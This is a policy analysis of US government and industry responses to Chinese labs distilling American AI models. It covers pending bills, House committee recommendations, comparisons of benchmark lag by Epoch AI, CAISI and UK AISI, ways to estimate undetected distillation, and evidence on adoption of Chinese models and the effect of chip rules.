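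*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October bill that would help companies defend themselves by having NIST develop guidance against the attacks and bring companies together to work on cyber defense. The bill would not punish anyone, so it carries little risk of retaliation. In 2025, Benjamin Jensen of CSIS suggested going much further and making it a crime to intentionally distill a model in violation of its terms of service. That would let a private company decide which uses of its product were criminal by rewriting its terms.

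Congress often includes measures like these in the annual defense bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8, after the House passed its own version in July. The committee did not mention distillation in its announcement, and releasing the text did not make it law.

The House committees on homeland security and on competition with China published the results of a joint investigation on November 20. They had begun in April by writing to companies that use Chinese models, and they also looked at how the models' developers had trained them, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). They made 12 recommendations under five headings:

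- Build an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models.
- Find out which models American organizations are running.
- Share information about threats and strengthen defenses.
- Impose costs on illicit extraction.
- Set lasting rules and work with allies.

According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the committees' proposals include a standard for where models come from and an "AI bill of materials" that would list a product's models for buyers. The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

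The paper devotes only about one page of roughly twelve to penalizing extraction. Its emphasis on alternatives is sensible, because a subsidized American open-weight model would give companies a reason to switch without a ban and would not invite retaliation as blacklisting DeepSeek would.

The committees also concluded that American companies help supply the data that trains Chinese models. Listing a lab might be more useful against this supply than against distillation. An American contractor that prepares unpublished coding material for a listed lab may be exporting software or technology, and therefore may need a license. Unlike most account resellers, the contractor is based in the United States and can be fined there.

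None of the 12 recommendations has legal force. The administration could carry out some of them itself, including new listings, but a ban covering private companies' work on critical infrastructure would probably need new legislation.

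## Measuring whether the measures work

To see whether their measures are working, officials can track how far Chinese models trail American ones, how much distillation American companies detect, and how widely people use Chinese models. All three are hard to measure, and showing that a diplomatic cable, a chip rule or a listing changed any of them is harder still. As of early December 2026, the clearest sign of an effect was the delayed release of a Chinese model, and that delay was reportedly due in part to American companies' own safeguards.

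### The gap in months

To estimate how far behind Chinese models are, an evaluator scores all models on the same scale and measures how much earlier an American model first matched the best Chinese one's score. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines dozens of benchmarks (standard tests), and found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

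The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, borrows a method from school exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

so a model has an even chance at a task that exactly matches its ability. CAISI then converts abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave that model 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. The odds therefore differ by a factor of

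10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14.

On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI judged V4 to be about as good as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

Most other estimates from 2026 are lower. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, matched an American model from December overall and one from February on cyber tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks and found a lag of four to seven months, down from a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025.

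| Evaluator | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on CAISI's tests | 8 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on DeepSeek's own reported results | 2 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
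| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |

#### How the choice of test changes the answer

DeepSeek V4 was two months behind or eight, depending on who picked the tests. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest why. These are some of the scores, in percent, next to two of Anthropic's models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 99.5 |
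| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (published software problems) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (unpublished software problems) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (building cyberattacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 57.2 |

All three models score close to the maximum on the first two tests, so any gap between them would be hard to see. Published problems can also end up in a model's training data. PortBench avoids both weaknesses, and GLM-5.2 scored about half as much as Mythos Preview on it. The wording of a prompt also affects scores. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended prompt for the mathematics tests and found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

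Kimi K3's position varied just as much. It led Arena's front-end coding test, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 but Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* On cyber tasks, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the American frontier. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from a Washington research group, cites scores on Epoch's index of 158 for K3 and 163 for Fable 5. Epoch AI found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since late 2024, so five points would be worth

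5 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 4 months.

Converting points into months is rough because the frontier rises in jumps. Epoch's average gap between open-weight and closed models was four months and 8 points, but the same formula would convert 8 points into seven months. A big American release immediately widens the gap in points, but it does not change when American models passed the best Chinese one.

Evaluators who report the gap in percent have produced the most dramatic swings. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3 percent. Two months later, Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that no Chinese model was in the top ten of an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The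 best of them, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 18 points ahead. That is a gap of

18 ÷ 65 ≈ 28 percent.

The percentages come from different tests, so they don't show that China's lag grew ninefold in two months. Artificial Analysis had also changed its test. The new version gives 60 percent of the weight to unpublished questions and 55 percent to complex multi-step tasks, where Chinese models are weaker. Some of the widening since January, when the gap was 4 points, reflects this change. But Huxiu says the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 and the best Chinese score by 1, and that increase looks real.

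The measured lag also depends on when it is measured. It is smallest on the day a strong Chinese model comes out and then grows by a month every month until the next one. An official who measured in early July 2026 and again after K3 appeared would have seen China catch up within weeks. It is safer to compare the lag at one strong Chinese release with the lag at the next.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to count models that American companies have built but not released. The forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* discusses Kimi K2.6, which came out in April. It puts the gap at under two months for released models but about six months if Mythos counts, because Anthropic already had Mythos in February. Released models matter to a customer choosing a product, but a government worried about military or cyber abilities has more reason to count the unreleased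 ones.

CAISI is the obvious office to keep a consistent record, since it uses unpublished tests and chose its test suite for V4 before seeing the results. But it has been unstable. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote in a letter to the commerce secretary that CAISI had lost two leaders since April, and cited press reports that the administration had blocked it from publishing some assessments.

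### The volume of distillation

American companies can count only the distillation they detect. Suppose Chinese labs send 100 million copying requests one year and the companies catch 10 percent of them. The next year the labs send 50 million, and the companies catch 40 percent with better tools. Detected requests would rise from 10 million to 20 million even though copying fell by half. Detected requests could also fall while copying rises, if the labs find resellers who hide their traffic better.

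No one regularly publishes even a count of detected requests. SCSP adds Anthropic's February and June disclosures to get at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. It warns that the figures are minimums and cover different periods. They also cover different labs, since the June letter was about Alibaba, so the larger June figure doesn't show that copying increased. Anthropic's October claim that it had cut extraction by 90 to 99 percent is the closest thing to a trend, but it covers only one company, and a lab that leaves Claude may turn to Gemini.

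A company could estimate how much it misses by using a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose one detection system flags 1,000 fraudulent accounts, a second system that works independently flags 800, and 400 accounts are on both lists. The first system has caught half of the accounts that the second one found, so it has probably caught about half of all of them, and the total is about

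1,000 × 800 ÷ 400 = 2,000.

The true total would probably be higher, because an account that hides well from one system tends to hide well from the other. The company could also run fake distillation campaigns against itself and see how many it catches. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all did this every quarter and gave the results to the government, officials could track changes over time. Officials could also watch what resellers charge for access to Claude. If that price rises sharply while Anthropic's own prices stay the same, the accounts have probably become harder to get.

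### Who uses Chinese models

The April cable warned governments against using models distilled from American ones, so adoption is a reasonable test of whether they listened. But it is weak evidence of whether copying has stopped, because cheap Chinese models could gain users even if the labs no longer distilled anything.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on competition with China found in November that Chinese open-weight models were "already widely used across the American economy", but that much of this use was hard to track. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and also held private roundtables and received classified briefings. This is good evidence that well-known companies consider Chinese models worth using, but three companies are too few to estimate what share of American businesses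 do. The committees also found that Chinese developers had begun to earn money from this popularity, which would make adoption matter more to the labs' budgets than it has so far.

Downloads are easier to count. CAISI reported in September 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January. stephenvantran (2026), a personal blog and therefore a weak source, reports that developers had adapted more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen and posted them on the sharing site Hugging Face. But download counts may not reflect how much a model is used. A bank can download a model once and use it for millions of customers, and an automated testing system may download the same file every night without ever using it.

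#### The claim about most of the world's AI

Fedasiuk wrote in August that Chinese open-source models account for "the majority of global AI workloads". He links to an item on the website OpenTools about Chinese models reaching a 60 percent market share. That number most likely describes OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch among hundreds of models, because OpenRouter publishes its traffic and most other services do not. Chinese models do well there. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that Xiaomi's models accounted for nearly a fifth of all tokens within a year of their release, and that one from Meituan reached the top three in June.

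OpenRouter carries only a small part of the world's AI traffic. It leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly, companies that buy from OpenAI or Anthropic under contract, and anyone who runs downloaded weights. A study that OpenRouter published with the investment firm a16z in December 2025 covered about 100 trillion tokens. Google had said two months earlier that it was processing 1,300 trillion a month across its products, so it handled as many tokens as the whole study in

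100 ÷ 1,300 × 30 ≈ 2.3 days.

OpenRouter's customers also shop around on price, which favors cheap models. And a share of tokens is not a share of spending. If Chinese models handled 60 percent of the tokens at a fifth of the American price, they would earn only

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 5) ≈ 23 percent

of the money. The defensible claim is that Chinese models are very popular among developers who choose models through one marketplace.

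Chinese models' price advantage may also be shrinking. Huxiu reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with $1.01 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored higher. If American companies drop Chinese models next year, they may do so because of price rather than US government action.

There is even less data on partner countries. The former officials Axios quoted in June predicted that foreigners would turn to Chinese models but didn't count how many had. According to NIST, CAISI's duties include assessing the adoption of foreign AI systems, so it could commission a survey of which AI models ministries, banks and hospitals use in a few partner countries.

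### Cause and effect

If the gap keeps widening in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the administration's chip rule contributed, because Anthropic had introduced its new safeguards a month before the rule took effect and American labs were also speeding up. Huxiu attributes China's difficulties partly to American labs' use of AI in their own research. The measures also affect one another. Copying could weaken the chip controls, as Reuters noted in November, and a chip shortage hurts a lab more once it can no longer copy.

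Past movements in the gap show why it is risky to draw quick conclusions from it. SCSP's approximate readings of Epoch's index put the gap at 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. Washington repeatedly tightened its chip controls while China was catching up fastest, and hardly anyone thinks the controls helped China. The gap then tripled before the cable, Anthropic's new safeguards or the November chip rule existed. Chinese engineering was also improving on its own. For example, Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips.

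Officials need to know how large the gap between American and Chinese models would have been without their measures. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make a similar argument about a different policy, a slowdown by American labs. They divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones and those that depend on the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other channels. The division is useful, but nobody can yet say how large each part is.

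There is no good comparison case for judging the effect of export controls. France's Mistral can buy all the Nvidia chips it can afford, yet its Medium 3 model scored 135 on Epoch's index in May 2025, just after Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 139. Mistral has much less money than Alibaba, so the comparison is weak evidence about chip controls. The Chinese developer Zhipu is on the US Entity List and its competitor Moonshot is not, but both face the same limits on chips, and they differ in many other ways.

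Comparing how quickly one lab's models improve at different skills may be more promising. Anthropic's new safeguards mainly protect Claude's reasoning. If distillation matters as much as American officials say, Chinese models should now improve more slowly at hard reasoning than at tasks where the finished answer is enough to learn from. CAISI could test for this with its existing tools.

#### The late models of November

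The best evidence of an effect so far comes from inside the Chinese industry. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It missed the date, which one person familiar with the matter attributed partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The same person said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power.

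These accounts fit what one would expect, and a Chinese lab has no obvious reason to advertise its dependence on American models. But they are anonymous, labs miss deadlines for many reasons, and blaming Washington lets a lab avoid blaming its own engineers. The safeguards are also the work of American companies. The predicted effects of the chip rule have not happened yet.

### What would count as success

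A diplomatic cable succeeds if a partner government does something it would not otherwise have done. A chip export rule should leave Chinese labs with less computing power, and eventually with models that are smaller or arrive later. Listing a lab is supposed to make it stop copying, or hold it back compared with unlisted labs.

| Measure | Early sign of success | Later result | Seen by early December 2026? |
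|---|---|---|---|
| April cable | A government investigates a reseller or changes its buying rules because of copying | Fewer accounts available to distillers | Neither, in public |
| November chip rule | Data centers drop Chinese customers | Longer gaps between Chinese models, and a growing lag on unpublished tests | The first has begun; it is too early for the second |
| Entity List | The lab's suspicious traffic falls after listing | It falls behind similar unlisted labs | Neither, in Zhipu's case; no lab is listed for distillation |

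The chip rule has the most evidence of an effect. The Business Times reports that Asian data centers are looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell by 7 percent, to $7.19, between the end of October and late November. A fall in Chinese demand would explain the lower price, although rental prices also fall when new chips come online. The gap on Artificial Analysis's index is not evidence that the rule works, because the models it ranked in early December had finished most or all of their training before the rule could affect them.

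Zhipu's record suggests that listing a lab may not slow it much. The company has reportedly continued to distill American models, and in June it released GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged to be probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at the time. A listing may have more effect on other countries than on the lab itself. The Business Times reports that Malaysia plans to alert its data centers about companies on American blacklists.

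Before the next listing, officials could record how much traffic each suspected lab sends, how its latest model performs on unpublished tests, and when its next model is due. With that baseline, they could better judge the listing's effect by checking whether the listed lab changed its behavior more than the others did.
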